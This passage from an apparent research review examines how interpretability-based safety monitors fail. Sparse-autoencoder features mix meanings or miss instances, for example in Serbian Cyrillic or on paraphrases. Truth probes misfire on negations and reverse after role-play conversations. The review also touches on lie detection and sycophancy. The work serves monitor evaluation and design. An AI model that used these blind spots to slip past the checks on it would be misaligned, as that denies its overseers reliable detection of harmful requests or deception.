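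PRISM's scores for SAE features were close to chance, with the best descriptions scoring 0.57 on GPT-2 Small and 0.54 on Gemma. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than SAE features. Part of the gap may come from their formula, which as printed counts a tie as a failure instead of half a success. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, and a pair is tied when the feature is inactive on both texts.

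PRISM also has the weakness that the BERT study revealed. All its excerpts come from one collection of web pages, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions depend on that collection. PRISM also samples only strong activations, so it misses any meaning that appears only at weaker ones.

### How far sparse autoencoders separate meanings

SAEs are supposed to remove the need for multiple labels by giving each concept its own feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that this requires at least as many features as concepts. Even with enough features, an SAE may not separate the concepts. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that had more than 50,000 features, one of which merged baked cookies with browser cookies. Another SAE, trained with a penalty on features that break down into others, separated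 the two senses, with one feature for the food and two for the web technology.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, turned this kind of example into a test. They collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". In half the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has different meanings, such as outer space and the space between someone's teeth. A good SAE should have the same strongest feature on the word when the meanings match and different ones when they don't. The test needs both parts because an SAE that activated features at random would almost always pass the second.

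Larger SAEs for GPT-2 Small did better, but accuracy levelled off once the dictionary had about 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions. Standard SAEs also outperformed top-k SAEs and another newer design, although researchers designed both to reconstruct better with the same number of active features. So improving an SAE on its training objective doesn't necessarily improve how well it separates meanings.

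The test has two limits. Minegishi and colleagues note that the strongest feature on "space" may reflect something other than the word's meaning. Two senses can also have different strongest features even if each feature responds to other things as well.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with the neurons of Gemma 2 2B. They listed the 80 most active neurons for each of four parts of speech, and about 38% of the listed neurons appeared on all four lists. With an SAE of about 16,000 features, the figure was 18%, a clear improvement that still leaves many features shared.

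They also measured how well each feature's activation strength distinguishes the concepts. With k equally common concepts, their score for one feature is √(I / log₂ k), where I is the information in bits that the activation gives about which concept is present. A feature that perfectly identifies the concept scores 1, and one with a score of 0.6 supplies 36% of the information needed. For parts of speech, the average was 0.34 for neurons, 0.54 for the smaller SAE and 0.60 for one with about 65,000 features. These averages may make SAEs look better than they are, because a feature that fires for only one concept scores 1 even if it fires just once.

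Grammatical categories seem unlikely to have features of their own. In the more recent *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) accurately recovered parts of speech from SAE activations, but they found compact groups of features behind each category instead of a single "noun" or "verb" feature.

Theory suggests that some mixing will remain however well an SAE trains. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that a model compresses the true strengths of its concepts, x, into activations Wx. Under their assumptions, one of the best possible SAEs reads the concepts as σ(WᵀWx), where σ sets negative values to zero. They work through a case with three concepts in a plane, 120° apart. Since cos 120° = −0.5, each reading is the concept's own strength minus half the strengths of the other two.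 If the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the readings are:

- concept 1: 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3
- concept 2: 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0
- concept 3: 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3, which becomes 0

The same overlap that causes false alarms also makes two of the three concepts vanish, which is a failure of sensitivity. If only one concept is on, its reading is exactly right and the other two readings are zero. Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs recover the true concepts when these are so sparse that two are almost never on at once.

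Their proof assumes that no two directions are less than 90° apart, which rules out the five-concept example. In that example, a standard SAE with the same directions would still give concept 1 a value of 0.62 when only concept 2 is on, at strength 2. A top-k SAE with k = 1 would avoid this error but fail whenever two concepts were on together. In Claude 3 Sonnet, hundreds of features can be on for a single token, so neither solution applies to a realistic case.

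### Using a polysemantic feature in a monitor

A polysemantic feature can still be useful to a monitor if something else resolves the ambiguity, such as a specified range of activation values. Choosing that range requires measuring the feature on harmful requests and on the kinds of harmless text the monitor will process, since a range that separates two news topics may not separate either from a third. It also requires knowing how common each concept is.

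Fereidouni and colleagues assume that all concepts are equally common when they estimate the probability that an activation came from a given concept. Suppose a harmful request is ten times as likely as a harmless text to produce a value in the chosen range. If half of all texts were harmful, 91% of the texts in that range would be harmful. If one text in 10,000 were harmful, only about 0.1% of the texts in that range would be. A range that works well on a balanced test set could then produce almost only false alarms, although it might still be useful for selecting texts for a check that takes more resources.

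Reading several features together is often more promising than reading one alone. In the five-concept example, a monitor could flag concept 1 only when its reading was above 0.5 and also the highest of the five. It would then no longer react to concept 2 alone. The groups of features that Bondielli and colleagues found for parts of speech also suggest reading features together. A probe on such a group can use features that would be unreliable individually.

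Specifying the context can also work. A feature that responds to both browser cookies and baked cookies can reasonably detect browser cookies on a forum for web developers, provided that nobody there discusses baking. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on BERT's activations that identified with high accuracy which of the four datasets a sentence came from, so the activations contained the information needed to choose a context. A monitor could first identify the kind of text and then apply the rule for that kind, as long as the feature's meaning doesn't shift within a conversation.

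Nobody would know which rule suits an untested kind of text, as with the separate truth features for cities and arithmetic. For example, the classifier would still assign a medical record to one of the four datasets, and the monitor would apply that dataset's rule.

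## When a feature misses instances of its concept

A feature can fail to activate on some instances of its concept. This is the opposite of the problem with polysemantic features, which activate on too many kinds of input.

### Writing new texts that should activate the feature

Tian and colleagues built a test of a feature's sensitivity that doesn't require a label for the feature. They ran 2 million tokens of ordinary text through a model and collected the ten passages that activated the feature most strongly, plus five from a sample that favoured stronger activations. They trimmed each passage to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, then read the 15 passages, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. For example, a feature that activates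 on "watermelon" in a news item about expensive fruit should also activate on the word in a sentence about a watermelon-eating competition.

If the label is left out of the prompt, a bad label can't count against the feature, as "belt" did in the case of "under someone's belt". When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the prompt, the new texts activated the features less often. They suspect that some labels were too general.

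The main results come from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features tested did well. An interpretability score of at least 0.9 means that another model could predict a feature's firings very well from a label. Of the 1,347 features that scored this high, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

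These scores are rough because they use only ten texts per feature. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, but one with a true sensitivity of 0.9 would almost never score that low. A few low scores may also come from flaws in the generated texts. For three of the eight clear features that scored zero, the generated texts began with the words that should have activated the feature, so the model had no earlier text to draw on.

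One possible explanation for the misses is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor examples. To test this, annotators looked at passages that activated a feature and rated how well one further passage matched them, without knowing where it came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% of 24 passages that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. Poor writing is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the misses, though the samples are too small to interpret the four-point gap. The feature may still have responded to some property that the annotators didn't notice.

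### Which features the averages leave out

Sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend across seven SAE designs, and it remained after they adjusted for how often features fire.

These averages cover only features that passed a filter. A feature needed 15 activating passages in the 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its shortened passages had to activate it again. The filter removed 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the widest SAEs. Across 112 smaller SAEs, filtering raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

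The filter is reasonable, since a feature that fails on its own shortened passage may just need more context. But a monitor for deception might depend on such a feature, because whether a statement is deceptive can depend on something much earlier in the conversation. The finding that most features do well therefore applies to fairly common features that need little context.

Huang and colleagues studied features near the activation cutoff in top-k SAEs, where a small change in wording can push a feature out of the top k even if its own score hardly changes. In GPT-2, with k set to 128, one feature ranked 128th on a sentence. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it fell to 155th and became inactive. Paraphrasing removed 94% of the activations closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. A monitor that counts any value above zero as a detection therefore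 relies partly on activations that a paraphrase would remove.

Their experiment also separated the effect of an SAE's width from that of k, the number of features it allows to be on. They trained GPT-2 SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k, then measured sensitivity for features that fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered average sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.50, while width made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues instead found that sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider and rose as more features were on.

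The two tests count different firings, which may explain the conflict. Two thirds of the passages in Tian and colleagues' test came from a feature's strongest firings, while Huang and colleagues counted every firing equally. A larger k lets in more weak firings, which are the easiest to lose. Huang and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs were also much narrower, with at most 12,288 features. When they increased the width from about 16,000 to 65,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, with k fixed at 64, sensitivity did fall slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65.

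They then added a training penalty for features that are active on a sentence but fall below their competitors on its paraphrase. On new texts, the penalty raised the sensitivity of the less common GPT-2 features from 0.47 to 0.56. It added only 1.7 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.93, and nothing in Gemma.

### Why a general feature falls silent

A feature can miss clear instances of its concept as well as borderline ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a pattern they called feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific feature fires. They traced it to the penalty on active features.

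For example, "math" is a general concept, or parent, and "algebra" is a specific one, or child, because every algebra text is also a math text. If the model represents them by perpendicular directions m and a, each of length 1, its activations are m + a on an algebra text and m on any other math text.

The SAE that a person would want has a math feature that contributes m and an algebra feature that contributes a. On an algebra text both fire at strength 1, so the penalty counts 2. But there is a cheaper solution. The algebra feature can contribute m + a by itself, which already includes everything the math feature would have added. The math feature can then read the activations along m − a, which gives these scores:

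- on an algebra text: (m − a)·(m + a) = 1 − 1 = 0
- on other mathematics: (m − a)·m = 1

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the penalty for an algebra text falls from 2 to 1. For 100 mathematics texts, 20 of them about algebra, the total penalty falls from 80 + 2 × 20 = 120 to 80 + 20 = 100. The math feature still has a specificity of 100%, but its sensitivity has fallen to 80%, and its strongest examples would all fit the label "math".

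In general, if p is the probability that the child is present and q the probability that the parent is present alone, absorption lowers the expected penalty from 2p + q to p + q. Chanin and colleagues proved that partial absorption reduces the penalty in proportion, so training can reach the lower-penalty solution in small steps. Many SAEs must keep every decoder column at length 1, so the algebra feature has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to contribute m + a, which is still less than 2. Top-k SAEs have no such penalty, but when the parent feature does not fire, another feature can fire in its place, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in these SAEs too.

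"A is for Absorption" looks for absorption in real SAEs using the first letter of a word, because nobody could dispute which words start with a given letter. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to stand for "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", for which the SAE had a separate feature.

The model still had the information that the main feature had missed, because the "short" feature carried it. The decoder direction of the "short" feature pointed towards "starts with S" about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S".

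Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features, which fits Tian and colleagues' results on both points. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature did not activate at all and one other feature clearly accounted for most of the concept's effect.

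A weaker form of absorption also appeared in simulations. When the strength of the parent concept varied across inputs, its feature still fired when the child concept was present, but at about 0.2 instead of 1. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss these cases. Some absorption appeared even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, so a strict hierarchy isn't necessary.

First letters are convenient for testing, but monitors are needed for concepts such as harmful requests. If a "harmful request" feature fails in the same way, its misses will fall on the kinds of harmful request that have their own features, perhaps including familiar ones such as instructions for making a bomb. An evaluator who tested only unusual requests could then overestimate how well the feature works in use.

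### Attempts to prevent absorption

The best-known remedy, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is to train an SAE with nested groups of features, each of which must reconstruct the activations without the features outside it. A math feature in the smallest group therefore has to cover algebra texts too, even if a larger group adds an algebra feature. In a simulation with known concepts, an ordinary SAE's parent feature stopped activating when a child concept was present, while the Matryoshka SAE avoided this problem.

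The small groups cause a different problem. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), an SAE with too few features mixes part of the children's directions into the parent, so its math feature would stand for mathematics plus a little algebra. Absorption does the opposite by subtracting the child's direction from the parent's reading. An intermediate weighting of the nested groups did better on several benchmarks than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka one. Preventing absorption doesn't seem to be enough to keep sensitivity high, since Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as they got wider.

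*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text and reports less absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. *C²R* (2026) penalises an SAE for spreading one concept over several features.

Another option is to require a parent feature to fire whenever its child does, but *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that this doesn't guarantee a real relation between them. In its experiments, one supposed child fired only on texts where the parent was weakly active, and those texts had no meaningful connection to the parent's concept.

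The penalty can also remove the specific features instead of silencing the general one. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) uses "absorption" for this case, in which apples, bananas and pears end up under one "fruit" direction. Suppose k of the specific concepts are present at once, and α measures how far each differs from the shared direction. Using one shared feature saves k − 1 penalties but adds α²k to the reconstruction error. The shared feature therefore gives a lower total loss when the penalty per feature exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With three concepts and α = 0.5, that threshold is 0.375. Above it, someone looking for an "apple" feature wouldn't find one, although a "fruit" feature would still respond to apples.

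### One sentence in two scripts

The test by Tian and colleagues can't reveal every gap because they instructed GPT-4.1-mini not to introduce kinds of variation absent from the 15 passages. If all 15 harmful requests were in English, the new requests would be too, and a feature that never fired on Spanish requests could still get a perfect score.

Translation can expose this gap, but it changes the words, the grammar and often the alphabet at once. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The word for "today" is *danas* in Latin and данас in Cyrillic. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), a small first study, compared the SAE features that were on for 30 Serbian sentences in each script, using five Gemma 3 models. The overlap, which is the number of features on for both texts divided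 by the number on for either, averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences, even though the model's tokens for the two scripts were entirely different. The overlap for the same sentence in two scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

The larger follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. Karne ran them through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which of an SAE's 16,384 features were active at the last token. The average overlap in active features was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when only the wording changed, and 0.50 when only the language changed, from Serbian to Russian.

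To isolate meaning, Karne compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases of them, which differed in script, language and wording. The overlap was still 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. At one middle layer, about 22 features were active per text. For two texts with 22 active features each, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 12, and 0.13 means about 5. Many features therefore respond to something that translation preserves.

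Karne then asked whether individual features were as reliable as their labels suggested. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "musical instruments". The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Karne counted a miss when a selected feature did not fire on another version of the same sentence.

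| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic-to-Latin ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases but 30.1% of Serbian sentences, averaged over the two scripts. They still tracked content in Serbian, since they fired on only 4% to 5% of unrelated Serbian sentences. But they were much less reliable than in English, and their labels didn't indicate this.

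The selection exaggerates the gap between languages. Every feature had already fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, so it was likely to fire on another version in the same language. Karne therefore treats the difference between Serbian and the other two languages as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because the selection used no Serbian text. At layer 53 the miss rate was 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic as in Latin, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. The sentences had the same meaning, grammar and words, so they differed only in alphabet and in how the model split them into tokens.

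Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms of text that the model saw less often in training. English makes up roughly 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%. Serbian is apparently written more often in Latin script than in Cyrillic online. The miss rates rise as the forms become rarer. But Karne compared only four forms and didn't have the model's training data.

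The miss rates do not directly measure failures to detect the labelled concept, because Karne read the features only at the last token. A feature that fired on "Olympic" in the middle of a sentence and then switched off would count as a miss, though a monitor that reads every token might catch it.

The other reason is that the concept was often absent from the sentence. Karne inspected 60 of the misses by hand and found the labelled concept, at least in part, in only 58% of the sentences. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, which is a loose match at best. The study therefore measures how consistently a feature responds to versions of the same sentence, which isn't quite the same as its sensitivity to the concept in its label. The labels looked sound under the usual check, since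 92% fitted the feature's own top examples at least partly.

### Results from other models and languages

The number of features that languages share varies greatly from model to model. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of five small models solving the same mathematics problems in six languages. They then counted how many of the 128 active features two languages had in common. In Gemma 3 4B, the overlap was 87% to 96%. In two Qwen models, it rose from 11–15% in the earlier layers tested to 50–62% in the later ones. It was between 1% and 17% in Phi-3-mini, and only 4% to 6% in Llama 3.2 3B.

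Karne's miss rates all come from Gemma models, so they could be a favourable case. When Karne repeated the overlap test on Llama 3.1 8B, the average overlap between the two scripts was 0.48, compared with 0.73 in Gemma. Nobody has measured how often labelled features miss Serbian in that Llama model. Bogdanov and Huang's figures also need caution, because they kept only problems that a model solved in all six languages. That left 60 problems for Llama and 137 for Gemma, so the SAEs were trained on different amounts of text.

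Language-specific features may depend more heavily on script. According to Karne's summary of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activates a largely different set of language-associated features. This is compatible with the large overlap in Serbian because the two studies looked at different kinds of features. Also, Serbian is commonly written in both scripts, while Latin spellings of languages that normally use another script are unusual text for a model.

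### When another feature fires instead

A feature can miss an instance of its concept even when the model doesn't. Karne points out that when a feature fails to fire on a Serbian sentence, a more general related feature may fire in its place, perhaps because the model is less certain about less familiar text. For example, a "sport" feature might fire instead of an "Olympic athletes" feature. In the "short" case, the reverse happens, and a specific feature replaces a general one.

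Karne didn't examine which features fired instead, so the Serbian results can't show whether the model failed to recognise the content. To help settle this, researchers could train a probe directly on the model's activations, using Serbian sentences with and without the concept, and test it on new sentences that the feature had missed. If the probe detected the concept, ablation could then show whether the model used that information, as ablation did for the first letter of "short". In the first-letter experiments, no SAE had features that performed as well as the probes.

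Someone studying how a model works needs to know whether the model can't recognise a request in Serbian Cyrillic or recognises it through another feature, because the two cases need different explanations. A monitor that reads only the original feature fails to raise an alarm in both cases.

Adding the replacement features to the monitor would help, but someone has to find them first. Chanin and colleagues could trace "short" because they knew which words begin with S and could look for the ones the main feature missed. They warn that describing a model's behaviour may take many more features than expected, since each absorbed case can have its own feature. Someone who chose the monitor's features from English examples would have no way of knowing which features replace them in Serbian Cyrillic.

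## When the same direction changes its meaning with context

Researchers have studied failures of uniformity most closely in directions that appear to encode truth, along which true sentences should score high and false ones low. To meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for beliefs, such a direction would have to separate true sentences from false ones in the same way whether a sentence contains "not", concerns arithmetic or comes at the end of a long conversation.

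### Probes that fail on "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported that probes could distinguish true statements from false ones even on subjects absent from the probes' training data. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta. Probes trained on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts.

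Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. A probe whose output was unrelated to truth would be right about half the time, so these probes were systematically misclassifying many negated sentences. This would happen if they tracked whether the words in a sentence are associated with each other, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are associated with or without "not".

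Adding negated sentences to the training data helped only a little. New probes trained on the affirmative versions of the facts and 550 negated statements about companies classified only 53% to 60% of the negated facts correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that accompanies truth in the training sentences. But the negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so training put little pressure on the probes to find a property that worked for both kinds of sentence.

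### A truth direction and a direction that reverses

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argued that models encode truth along two directions. The general direction, t_G, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The polarity direction, t_P, also separates them, but with the opposite sign for negated statements.

In a simplified version, let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then

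τ t_G + τ p t_P

For affirmative statements this equals τ(t_G + t_P), so a probe that trains only on them may learn the direction t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths g and s, this probe gives the following scores:

- on affirmative statements: τ(g² + s²)
- on negated statements: τ(g² − s²)

With g = 1 and s = 2, a true affirmative statement scores 5, but a true negated one scores −3 and a false negated one scores 3. The probe therefore classifies all the statements it trained on correctly but gets all their negations wrong. If g and s are equal, all negated statements score 0. If g is larger than s, the probe classifies both kinds correctly. A probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements can learn t_G alone, which avoids the problem.

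In a forum summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger described the same pattern in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. A classifier built on the two directions classified 94% of simple statements correctly. In more realistic scenarios, it detected a model's lies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe.

A reader of the summary asked whether t_G might itself be a combination of other features and reverse in some other context, such as French text. Bürger replied that no one could rule this out without testing every possible change of context. The polarity direction also seems to represent truth until someone tests it on negated sentences.

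Models may also not represent truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one line. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared separate directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models. The two were not exact opposites, and they were less opposed for the probe that generalised better. A low score on the "true" direction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents a statement as false.

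### Layers, tasks and instructions

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer of four models, for each of nine kinds of statement.

| Task | What the statement requires |
|---|---|
| F0 | One fact, such as that Paris is in France |
| F1 | A negated fact, such as that Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" |
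| F3 | Counting how many of two cities are in a country |
| F4 | Counting how many of five cities are in a country |
| F5 | Counting the cities in each of two countries, from a list of six |
| A1, A2, A3 | Checking an equation with one, two or three operations |

The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on F0 was almost perfect on new F0 statements from layer 4 onwards. But on the negated statements in F1, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that in nearly every pair of one true and one false statement, it ranked the false one higher. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data ranked the F1 statements correctly.

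The two-direction account helps explain this change. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. In the simplified version above, this means s is larger than g, so the probe should classify negated statements the wrong way round. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling.

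Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, so their description of it holds up, but Poulis and colleagues argue that it describes one stage in the model's processing. In earlier layers, the activations mostly reflect a mixture of truth and sentence form, and the model separates the two as processing continues. A researcher who examined only layer 7 or only layer 20 would have reached a different conclusion about how the model encodes truth.

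The best layer also depends on the task. Truth became readable in the early to middle layers for F0 to F3, but much later for arithmetic and for F4 and F5. F3 probably belongs with the easy tasks because a model can solve it by checking whether each of the two cities is in the country, without counting.

Probes often failed to transfer to harder statements, even at a late layer. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 itself reached 0.82. This difference is evidence against uniformity, because the information was there but lay along another direction. The F4 probe's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 doesn't count against uniformity, since the model may have miscounted some lists, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check its answers. Some probes transferred surprisingly well. One trained only on one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three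 simplest kinds of statement about cities.

Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the resulting truth directions were almost at right angles to the originals. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, but leaving out "Answer:" gave one close to the original. So the change may depend on whether the model is about to give a verdict or is only reading a statement.

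Two probes can point in different directions and still sort the same statements correctly, so the angle alone doesn't show that the probes stopped working. When Poulis and colleagues tested the original probes on the new prompts, the arithmetic probes lost some accuracy, while probes for simple facts failed sharply at certain layers.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have several truth directions, some of which work across many domains and others in only one. This could explain why probes transfer well in some cases and badly in others. Training a model to be an assistant moves sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, further from other kinds of truth, and probes for factual truth then fail to detect it. But a probe trained on all the domains together still finds a direction that works across them.

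### Whether stronger models are more uniform

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more favourable evidence in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They attribute the failure on negations mainly to the models, not the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in the 70B version trained to follow instructions.

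"Success" here meant only an AUROC above 0.5, so a probe that scored 0.55 would pass despite being of little use for monitoring. Bao and colleagues also probed each model at a single layer, between about a third and two fifths of the way through. For Llama 3.1 8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched. Some of the failures might therefore have disappeared at a later layer.

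Poulis and colleagues found that later-layer probes transferred well between F0, F1 and F2 in all four of their models, including Gemma 2 2B, which is much smaller than Llama 2 7B. This suggests that model size isn't the deciding factor. Using a late layer isn't always enough either, since Levinstein and Herrmann had read LLaMA 30b at layers 52, 56 and 60 out of 60. Newer models may represent negation better. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports that detectors of prompted lies improve with a model's capability but do much worse on lies that come from training.

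### Reversals during a conversation

The statements in these experiments mostly stood alone, but a monitor has to work on statements in the middle of a conversation. Some earlier text does little harm. Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B five example questions before each test question, and making three of the example answers wrong barely affected their truth probes. But *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) finds that text with no bearing on a sentence's truth can noticeably change the sentence's position on a truth direction.

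Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found cases where a direction's meaning reversed completely. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and recorded the activations on the answer. They trained a linear probe on general questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

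They summarised its performance in a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. Suppose there are two questions. At the start of a conversation, the factual answers score 2 and 1.5 and the non-factual ones −1 and −0.5, so the margin is (2 + 1) + (1.5 + 0.5) = 5. Later, the factual answers score −1 and 0.5 and the non-factual ones 1 and 1.5, so the margin is (−1 − 1) + (0.5 − 1.5) = −3. The negative margin means that the probe now scores the non-factual answers higher overall.

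Like AUROC, the margin can't be used to detect a shifting threshold. In one conversation, Lampinen and colleagues saw a general shift towards "non-factual" for both kinds of answer, in addition to the reversal.

The first prompt instructed the model to give the opposite of each real answer because it was "opposite day". Two examples followed, including the false statement that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After this short exchange, the margin on new science questions was negative. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. Similar reversals appeared in Qwen3 14B, a model from another company.

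One explanation was that the direction had only ever encoded which answer was appropriate to give, not whether it was factual. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labelled according to the facts. This probe could not succeed by tracking which answer the prompt called for, and they used its more robust direction in later experiments.

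They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Since machine consciousness is disputed, the chakras conversation provided questions with less ambiguous answers. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma's own answers in each setting.

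| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The readings on the robust direction followed a similar pattern in the two conversations. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. This reversal appeared at nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality. It was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change.

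The readings changed in much the same way when the researchers gave Gemma the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write the replies. So the fact that Gemma hadn't written either original conversation doesn't explain the reversal.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies. This moved the readings partway back, but the margin did not become positive.

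Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. The readings hardly changed after the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model, also named Gemma, becoming conscious. Unusual content alone therefore doesn't explain the reversals.

Finally, Lampinen and colleagues tried steering the model by adding a direction before its answer. With no earlier text, this made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, it made "No" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely, even though that conversation had also reversed the factuality readings. This experiment can't show what the factuality direction does, because it used a different direction, read before the answer rather than at the answer itself.

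### What the direction might stand for

The chakras conversation contained no good reason to change which claims are treated as true, so the reversal counts against the label "factual". There are two main ways to interpret it. The direction may have meant "factual" at first and something else later. Or it may have had one meaning throughout, such as "true for the character being played", which researchers mislabeled as "factual" because that character is normally a truthful assistant.

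In the same conversation, the direction still ranked answers about general science correctly but reversed its ranking of answers about chakras, so a simple change of sign can't be the explanation. If the direction's meaning changed, it changed for some subjects and not others.

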